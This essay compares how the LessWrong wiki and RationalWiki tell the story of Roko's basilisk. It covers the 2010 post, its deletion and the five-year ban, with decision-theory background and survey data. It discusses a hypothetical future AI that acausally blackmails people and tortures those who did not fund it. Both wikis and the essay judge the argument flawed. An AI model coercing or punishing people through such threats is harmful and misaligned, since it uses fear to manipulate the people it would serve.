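# How the LessWrong wiki and RationalWiki tell the story of Roko's basilisk

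## The 2010 post, its deletion and the ban on discussing it

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a powerful and benevolent future artificial intelligence (AI). Its conclusion is that the AI would have reason to punish people who foresaw it and did not help create it. The argument is supposed to endanger anyone who hears it. A user called Roko posted it in July 2010 on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the year before. Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned discussion of the subject. The ban lasted until October 2015.

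RationalWiki, a volunteer site that rebuts pseudoscience and crank ideas in a mocking style, tells the story at length in its article *Roko's basilisk*. LessWrong does the same in a wiki page it put up when the ban ended. Both pages say the argument fails, but they disagree about what the episode shows about LessWrong. Neither is easy to follow without some knowledge of decision theory, which Roko assumed his readers had.

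### The forum, the institute and the theory

LessWrong in 2010 was a community blog. *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* (2015), Rob Bensinger's post announcing the LessWrong wiki page, explains that anyone with a few points of "karma", the site's measure of standing, could publish there without anybody else's endorsement. The forum was backed by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which Yudkowsky had helped found and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). SIAI wanted a "Friendly" AI, a superintelligence that reliably preserves what humans value, to be built before one that did not. It depended on donations, and some users took donating very seriously. RationalWiki quotes one who wrote in April 2010 of working as a programmer and giving SIAI as much as possible.

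In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a Friendly AI should work out what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better, and pursue that. He called this coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He described the proposal as obsolete almost as soon as he had written it, but in 2010 people on LessWrong still discussed it as the plan. The AI in Roko's argument is the CEV-based AI that SIAI hoped for.

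The other ingredient is a dispute about how a rational agent should choose, usually introduced through Newcomb's problem. A being that predicts people's choices almost perfectly sets out two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The being has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the player would take only that box. The contents are already fixed when the player chooses.

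Under causal decision theory (CDT), the standard theory, an agent should weigh only what its act will cause. Taking the transparent box cannot change what is in the opaque one, so taking both is worth an extra $1,000 either way. A CDT agent therefore takes both, and almost always leaves with $1,000. If the being predicts correctly with probability *p*, players who take only the opaque box receive *p* × $1,000,000 on average, and players who take both receive $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000. At *p* = 0.99, that is $990,000 against $11,000. Taking one box pays better on average whenever *p* is above 0.5005.

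Yudkowsky's alternative, timeless decision theory (TDT), has the agent also consider logical links between its decision and those of agents that reason like it or predict it. If the being predicts the player's choice by running a good model of the player, the two choices will match because the same reasoning produces both. A TDT agent therefore treats its decision as settling both, takes one box and gets the million. The theory was unfinished. RationalWiki notes that Yudkowsky's 120-page paper on it puts off the formal statement of the algorithm.

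Acausal blackmail applies the same reasoning, but a person living today does the predicting and a future AI does the choosing. The AI would have liked the person to send money to its builders. By the time it exists, the person has either sent the money or kept it. Punishing someone who kept it uses up resources and cannot change the past, so a CDT agent would not do it, and anyone who understood that agent would know this. A TDT agent might reason differently, because the person's forecast of its decision mirrors the decision itself. For such an agent, carrying out the punishment is like giving up the $1,000. The agent accepts a loss at the time because being the kind of agent that does so brought in the larger sum.

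Acausal blackmail is a threat that works only because the victim predicts it, with no contact between the two parties. It requires a victim who can model the blackmailer well and who would give in to the threat. According to RationalWiki, the LessWrong contributor Stuart Armstrong wrote about the idea in March 2010, before Roko's post, drawing on what Yudkowsky had said at an SIAI workshop on decision theory.

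### The post of 23 July 2010

Roko was by then a prolific and well-respected poster, and an intern at SIAI. On 22 July he published *Public Choice and the Altruist’s Burden*, which reads mostly as a complaint about how doing good hurts the person who does it. He argued that markets pay people for being useful to strangers, while charity does not. In his account, someone who gives heavily to an efficient charity takes from a few people nearby, who notice and retaliate, and gives a tiny benefit to each of billions, who ignore it. People working on existential risks (human extinction or something close to it) had the added problem of seeming weird. Roko wrote that his family relations had suffered, and that a partner was pressing someone "vitally important" in the movement to do less. He said he knew of nobody who had given away 99.5% of their disposable income.

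He posted his remedy the next day under the title "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". LessWrong no longer hosts the post, but copies remain elsewhere, including one on RationalWiki that the anthropologist Beth Singler cites in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018). Both wikis quote the post's central passage.

The argument starts from the claim that every day without a Friendly AI, people die whom it could have saved, more than 150,000 of them according to RationalWiki's summary. An AI that cares about human welfare would therefore want to exist as early as possible, and would want people in its past to have funded work that makes a good outcome more likely.

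Roko then raised the "ominous possibility" that such an AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" and gave less than all of their disposable income. Precommitting means binding oneself in advance to an act that will look pointless when the time comes. He thought CEV might do this if it made its decisions acausally. People who ignored the problem would enjoy "a world of fun and plenty", while the "living hell" would be for people already working to reduce the risks, perhaps the less generous half of them. They could have foreseen the threat, and a threat of this kind only affects people who can foresee it.

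For the same reason, worrying about the punishment makes matters worse. A reader who decides to give more, just to be safe, has shown that the threat works, and Roko wrote that the AI would then be "even more likely to want to punish you". He also thought that people who had thought the argument through would be more likely to simulate the AI in their heads, which is the condition for being blackmailed at all. He granted that the punishment would be unjust, but called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian". In RationalWiki's retelling, the AI punishes simulations of the people concerned, which would let it reach the dead, but the central passage that both wikis quote doesn't include this detail.

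Roko's way out was to buy a lottery ticket and firmly promise to donate any winnings. Yudkowsky and many of his readers favoured the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which everything that can happen does happen in some branch of reality. The buyer would therefore win in some branch and make a very large donation there. Roko held that this would count as keeping one's side of the acausal bargain. In all the other branches, the buyer's family would lose only the price of a ticket. When a commenter asked whether he was actually doing all this, Roko answered, "Sure."

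Roko meant the argument as a reason to change the plan for Friendly AI, not as an appeal for money. He mentioned that one person at SIAI, who wanted to remain anonymous, had already worried about the scenario "to the point of having terrible nightmares".

### Yudkowsky's two comments

Yudkowsky replied in the thread, first quoting the sentence about the nightmares (which at least one later reader took for his own) and then writing, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." In capitals, he told readers not to think in sufficient detail about superintelligences that might be considering whether to blackmail them, because only such thinking could give a superintelligence a motive to follow through.

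Yudkowsky argued that there was an "obvious equilibrium", which was to "engage in all positive acausal trades and ignore all attempts at acausal blackmail". Blackmailers have no reason to threaten an agent that never gives in. He could not yet prove this formally because that would take a better version of TDT, and he wanted people to avoid the subject until somebody had the proof. He thought any acausal trade worth making could wait for a Friendly AI to handle it.

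Yudkowsky gave two purposes for the ban: to spare people "horrible nightmares" and to avoid giving distant superintelligences a motive to act against anyone foolish enough to think about them in sufficient detail. He immediately qualified the second, doubting that anyone so foolish knew enough detail and adding that he was not sure he did either. Yet he also wrote that "You have to be really clever to come up with a genuinely dangerous thought", and ended by saying that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things". Readers can find evidence in the comment both that he thought the threat would fail and that it alarmed him. Later quarrels about what he believed in 2010 go back to that mixture.

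According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky removed the post and the whole discussion within four hours and left a notice in their place, much cooler in tone than his earlier reply to Roko. He wrote that the post had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers", and that this would be enough to justify removing it even if everything in it were false, "which is hopefully the case". He asked users to drop the topic and warned that he would ban further comments on it. He did not name the affected readers or say how many there were. The nightmares Roko had reported cannot be the only damage he meant, because the person who had them was already worried before the post went up.

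Both comments treat the post as what LessWrong users call an information hazard, meaning information, true or false, that can harm the people who learn it or others. An article in The Conversation defines the term more narrowly, as a risk from spreading true information. Yudkowsky's notice would make little sense under that definition, since he hoped the ideas were wrong and thought the distress was reason enough to delete them. He later explained that he had feared some unknown variant of the argument, not Roko's version.

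### The name

In European legend, a basilisk is a serpent that kills with a look. The science fiction writer David Langford borrowed the word for his 1988 story "BLIT", about an image that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it. In a comment on Roko's post, the LessWrong user jimrandomh pointed out the post's resemblance to Langford's basilisk. For some months afterwards, users mostly called it "the Forbidden Post". The phrase "Roko's basilisk" first appeared in February 2011, in a comment by the user cousin_it, and according to RationalWiki it did not catch on in Google searches until late 2012. The name originally referred to the argument, which is supposed to harm anyone who takes it in, but many writers have since used it for the AI.

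### The ban, 2010 to 2015

Roko left LessWrong soon after the deletion, but he had not been banned. A commenter on Bensinger's post recalled that Yudkowsky banned only the topic and that Roko then deleted his own account, and Bensinger corrected his post accordingly. Roko's other posts and comments were also deleted.

Roko came back briefly in December 2010, in a thread about research careers called *Best career models for doing research?* "I wish I had never learned about any of these ideas," he wrote. He wished he had never come across the link that first led him to transhumanism, and he put the probability of the harm he had in mind at about 1 in 500. Users in the same thread were discovering how the ban worked. One of them had mentioned Roko's post in a single comment and asked for a chance to edit the comment if it crossed the line. It was removed without notice, and its writer at first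 assumed that people were ignoring it. One reaction was, "Even the people being censored don't know it."

Another user tried to pressure the moderators into ending the censorship. In October 2010 he said that whenever he saw them censor a post, he would email right-wing bloggers in the hope of provoking harmful regulation, which would make a global catastrophe very slightly more likely. In December he reported that he had carried out the threat 20 minutes after Yudkowsky censored a post. Yudkowsky did not give way. Moderators continued to delete comments from time to time, leaving rows of "comment deleted", and users who wanted to discuss the basilisk hinted at it. RationalWiki's editors, who were covering the affair by then, observed that many of the deleted comments were arguments against the basilisk, so anyone frightened of it had fewer rebuttals to read.

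About two and a half years after the original post, Yudkowsky opened an uncensored thread on Reddit and discussed the basilisk there. The ban on LessWrong stood until October 2015, when Bensinger announced the new wiki page and told users they were free to link to it. Moderators could still remove discussions they judged particularly poor.

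## What RationalWiki says and how it argues

While LessWrong kept the basilisk off its own pages, people who searched for it found RationalWiki. In November 2014 the popular webcomic xkcd mentioned the argument, and LessWrong users discussed the visitors this was likely to bring in a thread called *xkcd on the AI box experiment*. One user said that RationalWiki's article was at the top of Google's results and suggested a page on what LessWrong users actually thought, which LessWrong put up almost a year later.

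### A site that does not aim for neutrality

Contributors who had fallen out with Conservapedia, a conservative rival to Wikipedia, started RationalWiki in 2007. In their description of the site, as it stood in March 2021, its editors write that they "explicitly do not aim for a neutral point of view". Where the scientific consensus favors one side of a question, they think they should present both sides together and say which is right. They encourage original research, and they want articles to be fun to write as well as to read, because volunteers lose interest otherwise. They call the site's viewpoint "SPOV" but have never settled whether that means a scientific point of view with snark added or "Snarky Point of View (plus science)".

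LordSnow (2012) opened a LessWrong thread about the site, *RationalWiki's take on LW*, in which RationalWiki was poorly received. A much-upvoted commenter, Vladimir_M, called it heavily ideological. He said its writers assumed mainstream academia was correct and treated any serious dissenter as a crackpot or an extremist, a habit he thought harmless in physics but bad almost everywhere else. The RationalWiki editor David Gerard answered that it was really a skeptics' wiki. Another user thought the site was at least open about its biases.

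LessWrong's views on AI and quantum mechanics were the kind of dissent that RationalWiki's editors like to mock, so the tone of the basilisk article is weak evidence about the basilisk. But the article has almost a hundred references, many of them links to the LessWrong posts and comments it discusses, so a patient reader can check much of it.

### From a paragraph to an article

RationalWiki first covered the basilisk in its general entry on LessWrong. A sarcastic passage there described members of a "rationalist" movement who believed in what amounted to a Hell, where they would go if they got AI badly wrong. When LessWrong users objected, a RationalWiki editor replied that the wording came from an upvoted LessWrong comment.

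That entry was then about the only public discussion of the subject, and according to the March 2021 text of *Roko's basilisk*, the site's editors "started getting email from distressed LW readers" who wanted help with an idea they could not discuss on LessWrong. The editors wrote the separate article because answering people one at a time did not scale. They don't say how many emails they received, so we have only their word for this part of the story.

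Editors have reworded the article since. In the 2014 thread, one LessWrong user found it not nearly as bad as Yudkowsky had claimed, and guessed that it might have changed. The opening that Bensinger quoted in October 2015 introduced the basilisk as a futurist version of Pascal's wager and "an argument used to try and suggest" that people should adopt certain singularitarian beliefs, or even give money to the cause (singularitarians expect a superintelligence to transform the world). In the March 2021 text, the basilisk "resembles" Pascal's wager and "suggests" that people should accept such ideas or pay for their development. This version drops the word "used", which had hinted that somebody was raising money with the argument.

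The 2021 opening also has a disclaimer that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky advocates the basilisk as true, although "they do advocate almost all of the premises that add up to it". Bensinger's quotation is too short to show whether the disclaimer was already there in 2015. Even after the rewording, the opening presents the argument as a reason to support building the AI. A passage much further down says that Roko wanted to change the plan for the AI, so readers who stop after the introduction will get his purpose backwards.

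### The beliefs RationalWiki counts as premises

A long background section in *Roko's basilisk* backs up the remark about premises. It covers six beliefs, most of them with links to Yudkowsky's posts:

- A superintelligence is coming, and its builders must make it Friendly.
- People can add up good and harm as numbers and act on the total.
- A simulation of you is you.
- The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true.
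- Timeless decision theory is the right account of rational choice.
- Two parties who can only predict each other can still strike a bargain, which is what LessWrong users call acausal trade.

RationalWiki's editors are hardest on the arithmetic. LessWrong's slogan "shut up and multiply" meant multiplying the probability of an outcome by its size and trusting the product over one's intuitions. In 2007 Yudkowsky asked whether it would be better to torture one person for 50 years or to let a large enough number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye, and said that torture was the obvious answer. The editors tie this reasoning to fundraising, citing a recorded talk's estimate that $100 of funding for the institute would save about 800 lives, or eight per dollar. Luke Muehlhauser complained that critics took the figure out of context. Anna Salamon of the Center for Applied Rationality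 said in January 2014 that her own estimate had fallen but was still high, and that she would not call any particular calculation robust.

Most of the six were common beliefs on LessWrong, but the basilisk does not depend on all of them. The threat does not require many worlds, which Roko needed only for his lottery ticket. RationalWiki also claims that the basilisk becomes "meaningless" for anyone who does not regard a copy as himself, because he would not feel the copy's pain. That is a good point about people who die before the AI arrives, but the AI could punish anyone still alive directly, without a simulation.

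The word "almost" in the disclaimer is also important, because an argument fails if one premise fails. Yudkowsky rejected the premise that the AI would gain anything by making the threat. A LessWrong user could consistently hold all six beliefs and think that Roko was wrong.

### God, prayer and Pascal

Most of the mockery in the March 2021 text is religious. RationalWiki's editors advise readers to substitute "God" for "artificial intelligence" and "prayer" for "acausal trade". They write that the institute behind LessWrong exists to "make this friendly local god happen before a bad local god happens". In a footnote, they point to theologians who held that people who never hear of the true religion may be saved, while those who hear of it and reject it go to Hell. The basilisk similarly spares anyone who has never thought about it. The editors also write "Alternatively the whole idea could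 just be really silly", after several paragraphs on how a future AI might deter people in its past.

The parallels are real and help a newcomer grasp the basic idea quickly, but they don't refute it. A believer in acausal trade would say that the trade needs only two parties who predict each other accurately. That is a claim about computation, and its resemblance to other ideas doesn't determine whether it is true.

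The comparison with Pascal's wager is more substantive. The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that a person unsure of God's existence should live as a believer anyway. A religious life requires a finite sacrifice and the possible reward is infinite, so he reasoned that any chance above zero that God exists is enough to justify it. The usual reply is that there are many possible gods, including some who would punish a person for believing out of calculation.

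RationalWiki points out that the basilisk differs in three ways: it demands much more (every spare penny), its punishment seems to be enormous but finite, and the only reward is escaping that punishment. Because the stakes are finite, the probability of punishment matters again. If *p* is that probability, *H* is how bad the punishment would be and *c* is the cost of obeying, then obeying is worthwhile only if *p* × *H* is greater than *c*. The site's main refutation is an argument that *p* is tiny.

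### The chain of conditions

The March 2021 text of *Roko's basilisk* lists a dozen things that would all have to be true. A human brain must be able to meaningfully model a superintelligence, which the article compares to an ant modelling a human. This particular AI must have a non-negligible chance of ever existing, meaning better than 1 in 10^30. It must be able to reconstruct a close copy of the person, have no better use for its resources, and think punishment worthwhile even though it already exists. The copy's pain must matter to the original. Timeless decision theory must be so clearly right that any Friendly superintelligence would adopt it, and acausal trade must make sense.

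The probability that several conditions all hold is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. The editors give no figures for most of their conditions. For illustration, if ten independent conditions each have a probability of 1 in 10, the probability that all ten hold is (1/10)^10, or 1 in 10 billion. The editors take the principle from Yudkowsky, who warned LessWrong's readers in 2007 that added detail makes a story more persuasive but less probable.

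The assumption that the conditions are independent is doubtful. An AI able to reconstruct the dead would presumably have resources to spare, so granting one condition makes another more likely. If each of the ten had a probability of 9 in 10 given the ones before it, the joint probability would be about 35%. The result also depends on how finely the list divides the story, and some of its entries aren't necessary. For instance, timeless decision theory only has to appeal to the AI that somebody actually builds. The editors then overreach when they conclude that the more convincing a story is, the less likely it is, because extra conditions, not persuasiveness, lower a story's probability.

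Several of the conditions look very improbable on their own, and the first may be enough to make the whole scenario improbable. Yudkowsky wrote in July 2014 that a person would need more technical detail about the hypothetical AI than anyone on Earth had, including himself.

A participant in the original 2010 thread pointed out that a small probability does not settle the matter for someone who shuts up and multiplies. Another user had thought that even 10^-9 was too high a probability for Roko's AI. The participant replied, in a comment RationalWiki quotes in a footnote, that the gain from reducing existential risk could outweigh such a low probability because "10^50 lives are at stake". Multiplying the two numbers gives 10^41 lives, and the editors' own threshold of 1 in 10^30 would still give 10^20.

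Yudkowsky countered in the same discussion that one could just as reasonably postulate an opposite AI. Suppose an AI that punishes people for not helping has probability *p*, one that punishes them for helping has probability *q*, and both punishments have size *H*. The expected benefit of helping is then (*p* − *q*) × *H*, minus whatever the person gives up to help. If *p* and *q* are equal, only that loss is left, however large *H* is. This is the many-gods reply to Pascal, and in 2020 Roko himself said that it defeats the basilisk.

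This argument works only if the two probabilities are equal or nearly so. With 10^50 lives at stake, a difference of 1 in 10^40 would still be worth 10 billion lives. A later objection on LessWrong was that a simple basilisk seems more likely than an AI built to torture those who obey a simple basilisk. RationalWiki's editors answer that humans know far too little about the range of possible superintelligences to rank them, and that a speculation picked out of so many is hardly better than no information at all. They also think people should refuse to run their lives by tiny probabilities of vast outcomes, and here too they can cite LessWrong, whose users had discussed the problem under the name "Pascal's mugging". That refusal is common sense, but it abandons the multiplication rule, so someone committed to that rule would not accept it.

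### The ban as bad management

On the ban, RationalWiki argues that LessWrong already had a working way to deal with silly posts, which was to vote them down and forget them. This time, according to the 2021 text, Yudkowsky "promptly hit the roof" and made the post famous. RationalWiki calls the affair a "spectacular failure at community management" and a case of the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress information draws attention to it. This criticism is hard to dispute, since Yudkowsky himself later called the removal "a huge mistake".

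The article is weaker where its editors pile up criticisms. They accuse Yudkowsky of telling critics on Reddit that their arguments were flawed while refusing to say why, yet they also quote a Reddit comment in which he gives a reason: under his decision theories, rational agents ignore blackmail. They also mention that MIRI asked LessWrong users in April 2014 for scary scenarios of an AI takeover, "for marketing purposes", though that request had nothing to do with the ban.

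### Who believed it, and who was afraid

LessWrong's wiki page *Roko's basilisk* accuses RationalWiki of spreading the assumption that the ban happened because LessWrong users accepted the argument. RationalWiki's March 2021 text makes the weaker claim that the argument was "taken quite seriously by some people", mainly on LessWrong. It also describes readers who were seriously distressed even though they were fairly sure the idea was silly.

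Besides the emails, the editors cite posters who tried to work out how to erase the traces of their lives so that no future AI could reconstruct them. They also quote Michael Anissimov, formerly MIRI's advocacy director, who told fellow neoreactionaries (members of an anti-democratic movement) in 2013 that people were foolish not to take the basilisk seriously. These examples show that some people took the basilisk seriously, but they don't indicate how many.

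The *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* reports that 3,083 LessWrong users and readers of related blogs responded to the survey between 24 March and 1 May. About half of them answered the questions on the basilisk.

| Question | Yes | Qualified yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever felt any sort of anxiety about it? | 142 (8.8%) | 189 (11.8%), only because they worry about everything | 1,275 (79.4%) |
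| Worrying about it now? | 29 (1.8%) | 60 (3.7%), only because they worry about everything | 1,522 (94.5%) |
| Is Roko's argument correct? | 75 (5.1%) | 339 (23.1%), but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons | 1,055 (71.8%) |

RationalWiki reprints only the answers about ever having felt anxiety. Its editors concede that the result is statistically invalid because the participants selected themselves, but they still see "non-negligible ongoing concern" in it. Only the question about current worry can show whether concern is ongoing, and just 89 people said yes to it in either form.

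Anxiety and belief are also different things. A person can think an argument unsound and still lose sleep over it, as the editors themselves stress. Even the 75 who called the argument correct are probably too many, since eight of them had said earlier in the survey that they did not know what the basilisk was. Most of the worry was brief. Of the 804 people who gave a length of time they had spent worrying, 711 chose an hour or less, and eight chose something longer than a month. (Far more people gave a length of time than admitted to any anxiety, so the wording evidently mattered.)

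Self-selection could bias these numbers in either direction. People whom the subject upset may have left the community or skipped the questions, and people who found it funny may have ticked "yes". Still, the survey fits the impression of Gwern, a long-standing contributor, who wrote that "Only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously." Another user guessed that fewer than ten people believed it, and that a somewhat larger group avoided the topic just in case, because of how Yudkowsky had reacted. RationalWiki's "some people" is accurate if readers don't take it to mean "many".

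### Advice to worried readers

The March 2021 text of *Roko's basilisk* changes tone in a section for the few readers who are worried, "So you're worrying about the Basilisk". The editors say they write it from inside LessWrong's way of thinking, for people who already share it. The section includes the chain of conditions, the opposite AI and Yudkowsky's advice to ignore acausal blackmail. It also borrows a point from the science fiction writer Charles Stross. If the AI grows by repeatedly improving a simpler program, people alive today have only a remote part in its existence, and punishing them would be like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for failing to foresee him.

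The rest is practical advice. The editors write that decision theories do not bind human beings, and that someone who gets terrible results from a theory may drop it. They tell the reader that he is "a human, made of meat like everyone else", and should spend time with people who don't talk about LessWrong topics. They recommend a therapist for anxiety that persists after the reader knows it is unreasonable, and note that university therapists will probably have seen such cases. Anyone who needs more help can ask on the article's talk page. Gerard later said that the emails had stopped once the article was up.

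## What the LessWrong wiki page says and how well its corrections hold

On 5 October 2015 Rob Bensinger announced LessWrong's new wiki page on the basilisk in a post titled *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*. He also made three points that he thought people on other sites kept missing. He wrote that LessWrong's users had generally rejected Roko's argument, that Roko had not been trying to raise money, and that what counts as correct decision-making is still an open question in philosophy and computer science. The wiki page makes the same corrections at greater length, with a primer on decision theory and long quotations from Yudkowsky.

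### Who wrote the page

Bensinger seems to have written most of the wiki page. A commenter thanked him for his "thorough and even-handed wiki entry", and when another asked why Roko's argument failed, Bensinger replied that the wiki page covered this and that he hadn't copied the full article into his post. By the end of December 2015, the page had a section on "weirdness points", the idea that people who promote many odd beliefs at once will struggle to get others to consider any of them. A user called Greenrd asked on the LessWrong talk page why the section was there and considered removing it, but it is still on the page.

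Other people have edited the page since, as the revision history of LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* shows. In September 2020 Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg restored almost 15,000 characters, mostly missing quotations, so for some time before then the page had given readers its conclusions without much of the evidence. In February 2021 the user habryka deleted a paragraph arguing that, because people who worried about the basilisk felt impending doom, it was already torturing them. Quintin Pope added a section on threats in July 2022.

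Bensinger rewrote part of the summary on 12 August 2022. According to the earlier version, an AI that already exists can't affect the probability of its existence, so torturing people for their past decisions would waste resources. In the new wording, the AI will "by default" see torture as a waste because torture doesn't causally further its plans. This is an improvement because the old sentence assumed causal decision theory, which the agents in Roko's argument reject. Bensinger also replaced the statement that "it is not clear" whether theories like TDT can be blackmailed with one that says only that an ability to make acausal threats "doesn't imply" vulnerability to blackmail. Both statements are accurate, but the old one left the question more clearly open.

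### Alice and Bob

The page introduces decision theory through the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get $10 each, and two who defect get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays better whatever the other player does, so CDT recommends it. Against an exact copy of oneself, though, the only possible outcomes are $10 each or $1 each, and CDT still recommends defecting, which leads to $1. Yudkowsky designed TDT to get the $10. The cryptographer Wei Dai later proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), whose most popular version picks the best overall policy instead of the best single act.

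The wiki page then retells Roko's threat as a story about two agents, Alice, who lives now, and Bob, who will exist later. Bob's program does things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she didn't. Alice knows Bob's source code exactly, so she knows this before he exists. If she is certain that he will exist, she seems to have no choice but to pay.

The page has no figures for what any of this is worth to Bob. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Alice's money is worth 10 to him and that punishing her costs him 1. He then ends up with the following:

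| Bob's policy | Alice pays if she expects punishment | Alice never pays |
|---|---|---|
| Punish her if she doesn't pay | 10 | −1 |
| Never punish | 0 | 0 |

Bob decides after Alice does. If he follows CDT, he never punishes her. If she paid, he has his 10 and nobody to punish, and if she didn't, punishing her would take him from 0 to −1. Alice can see in his code that he won't punish her, so she keeps her money.

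If Bob follows TDT or UDT, he can treat his policy and Alice's prediction of it as linked, because Alice in effect has a copy of his program in her head. If Alice pays when she expects punishment, he compares 10 with 0 and adopts the threat. If she never pays, he compares −1 with 0 and leaves her alone. Whatever his decision theory, Bob has no motive to threaten Alice if he can foresee that she will refuse.

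Yudkowsky had already recommended this policy in 2010, and RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* gives worried readers the same advice. It argues that a tool that doesn't work won't be used, and that if you refuse every acausal deal based on punishment, "you make the tool useless".

### Whether Alice can count on refusing

Refusal works only if Bob expects it. If he thinks Alice will give in with probability *q*, then with the invented figures above the threat is worth 10*q* − (1 − *q*), or 11*q* − 1, to him, which is positive whenever *q* is more than 1 in 11. The exact threshold is arbitrary, but it will be low whenever Bob would lose much less by punishing Alice than he would gain from the money.

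A commenter on Bensinger's post raised this worry without the arithmetic, objecting that humans can't reliably commit themselves in advance. Bensinger agreed that people don't follow any decision theory consistently, and that they sometimes give in to ordinary blackmail and sometimes resist it. But he thought Roko needed to show either that rationality requires giving in or that some human weakness makes it inevitable, and that Roko had shown neither. That is a fair criticism of Roko, though it is less helpful to an anxious person who doubts his own resolve.

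The same commenter pointed out that if Alice can commit herself to ignoring threats, Bob can commit himself to ignoring her commitment. He can do this even if he is born later, provided he reasons acausally. The section that Pope added in 2022 contains a possible answer, although it comes from a remark by Yudkowsky about such races to commit first, not about the basilisk. He imagines a game in which another player deserves $5 but demands $6 and threatens to leave both of them with nothing. Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player would then get slightly less than $5 on average, and making the demand early or stubbornly wouldn't help. By the same reasoning, Alice could even give in to Bob now and then, provided she did it less than one time in 11. Yudkowsky wrote that he expected the correct version of this reasoning to work in general, but he didn't prove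 it.

LessWrong's page admits that there is no proof, and that nobody has formally defined an equilibrium free of blackmail. Nobody has shown that agents using TDT or UDT give in to blackmail either, and according to the page, such a result would suggest that these weren't the right theories. Even if so, somebody could still build an AI that uses a wrong theory, and Bensinger granted in the comments that some decision theories probably do let agents blackmail each other acausally. In 2010 Yudkowsky had told users to stay off the subject until someone had the proof, but LessWrong ended the ban without one.

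Yudkowsky's stronger argument is that nobody yet knows enough about a future superintelligence to get blackmailed by it, even if they tried. In the example, Alice has Bob's exact source code, and no human has anything like that for a future superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote on Reddit in 2014 that even two agents who both want to cooperate can do so under his theory only if they know certain things about each other.

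Bob also has an incentive to bluff. He would most like Alice to believe in the punishment and comply, but if she doesn't, he would rather not spend resources carrying it out. Alice should therefore act on the threat only if she has very good evidence that he isn't bluffing. One commenter objected that a superintelligence would surely be able to fool people. Bensinger replied that it might do so once it existed, but that the rough model of it in his own head couldn't fool him.

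In the same comments, a user called anon85 unintentionally demonstrated the problem by saying that in a single prisoner's dilemma he would pretend to share his opponent's philosophy and then defect. Another user, entirelyuseless, said he would cooperate with anyone whose reasoning he couldn't tell apart from his own. If humans who speak the same language can't verify each other's decision procedures, they are unlikely to be able to verify those of an AI that doesn't exist yet. This argument doesn't depend on which decision theory is right, so it is probably the best reason on the page not to worry.

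It may not be Yudkowsky's whole argument. He wrote that he was explaining the obstacles reluctantly, in case somebody found a way around them, and that he was withholding other obstacles.

Bensinger also complained that jokey articles make readers think only hobbyists discuss such things, and compared them to a takedown of string theory written for people who have never heard of it. He is right that academics disagree about Newcomb's problem, and newcomers should know that. But the wiki page is slanted too. It defines "Newcomblike" problems as the ones where CDT "fails", yet it also describes CDT as the most popular theory among working decision theorists, many of whom would presumably reject that definition. The academic dispute also gives little support to acausal blackmail, which requires much more than taking one box.

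### What Roko was arguing for

RationalWiki's introduction presents the basilisk as a reason to support the AI's development. Bensinger answers in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* that "the opposite is true", because Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind. His evidence is an exchange from the 2010 thread. A commenter called Gerard (the exchange doesn't show whether he was RationalWiki's David Gerard) wrote that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to SIAI's gates, not more money. Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted to replace CEV with something that couldn't use negative incentives on people working to reduce existential risk.

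This is good evidence because Roko wrote it at the time. RationalWiki's editors accept at least part of the point, writing in the background section of their 2021 text that "part of Roko's motivation" was to point out a possible flaw in CEV.

Still, "the opposite" is too strong. In the same post, Roko advised donors to buy a lottery ticket and promise any winnings to the cause, a scheme that neither Bensinger's post nor the wiki page mentions. In terms of the example, the ticket buyer is an Alice who tries to satisfy Bob by paying very little. Roko was giving donors a cheap way to meet the AI's demand while asking its designers to build an AI that wouldn't make the demand, and the two proposals don't contradict each other.

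In the pitchfork comment, Roko asked for an AI with different goals. He wasn't arguing against Friendly AI research in general there, either. Bensinger is right that Roko wasn't using a threat to raise money, but he gives readers the false impression that Roko simply wanted people to stop.

Bensinger traces the misreading to a confusion between "P implies Q" and "P; therefore Q". Someone who says an AI would give people a reason to donate may be arguing against building it. That explains how a hurried reader could mistake Roko's argument against such an AI for an argument in favor of it, although his reasoning doesn't quite have the form of a refutation. The user gjm observed in the comments that the prospect of being tortured under a moral theory doesn't make the theory false. Houshalter, who was defending Roko, preferred a plainer version: such an AI would torture me, I don't want to be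 tortured, so I don't want anyone to build it.

Bensinger was puzzled that Roko published the post, since by Roko's own logic it put readers at risk. He guessed that Roko wanted an argument shocking enough to move an audience used to dismissing objections to utilitarianism, and that he accepted the danger to readers for the greater good, which Bensinger found ironic. Another commenter saw nothing odd in the decision, reasoning that somebody else would have thought of the argument eventually, and that the earlier people knew about the flaw, the more time they would have to fix it.

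### What the ban says about Yudkowsky's beliefs

According to LessWrong's page, the ban was part of "a general site policy against spreading potential information hazards". If LessWrong had such a policy in July 2010, its users don't seem to have known about it. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* cites a LessWrong thread from that December titled "Should LW have a public censorship policy?"

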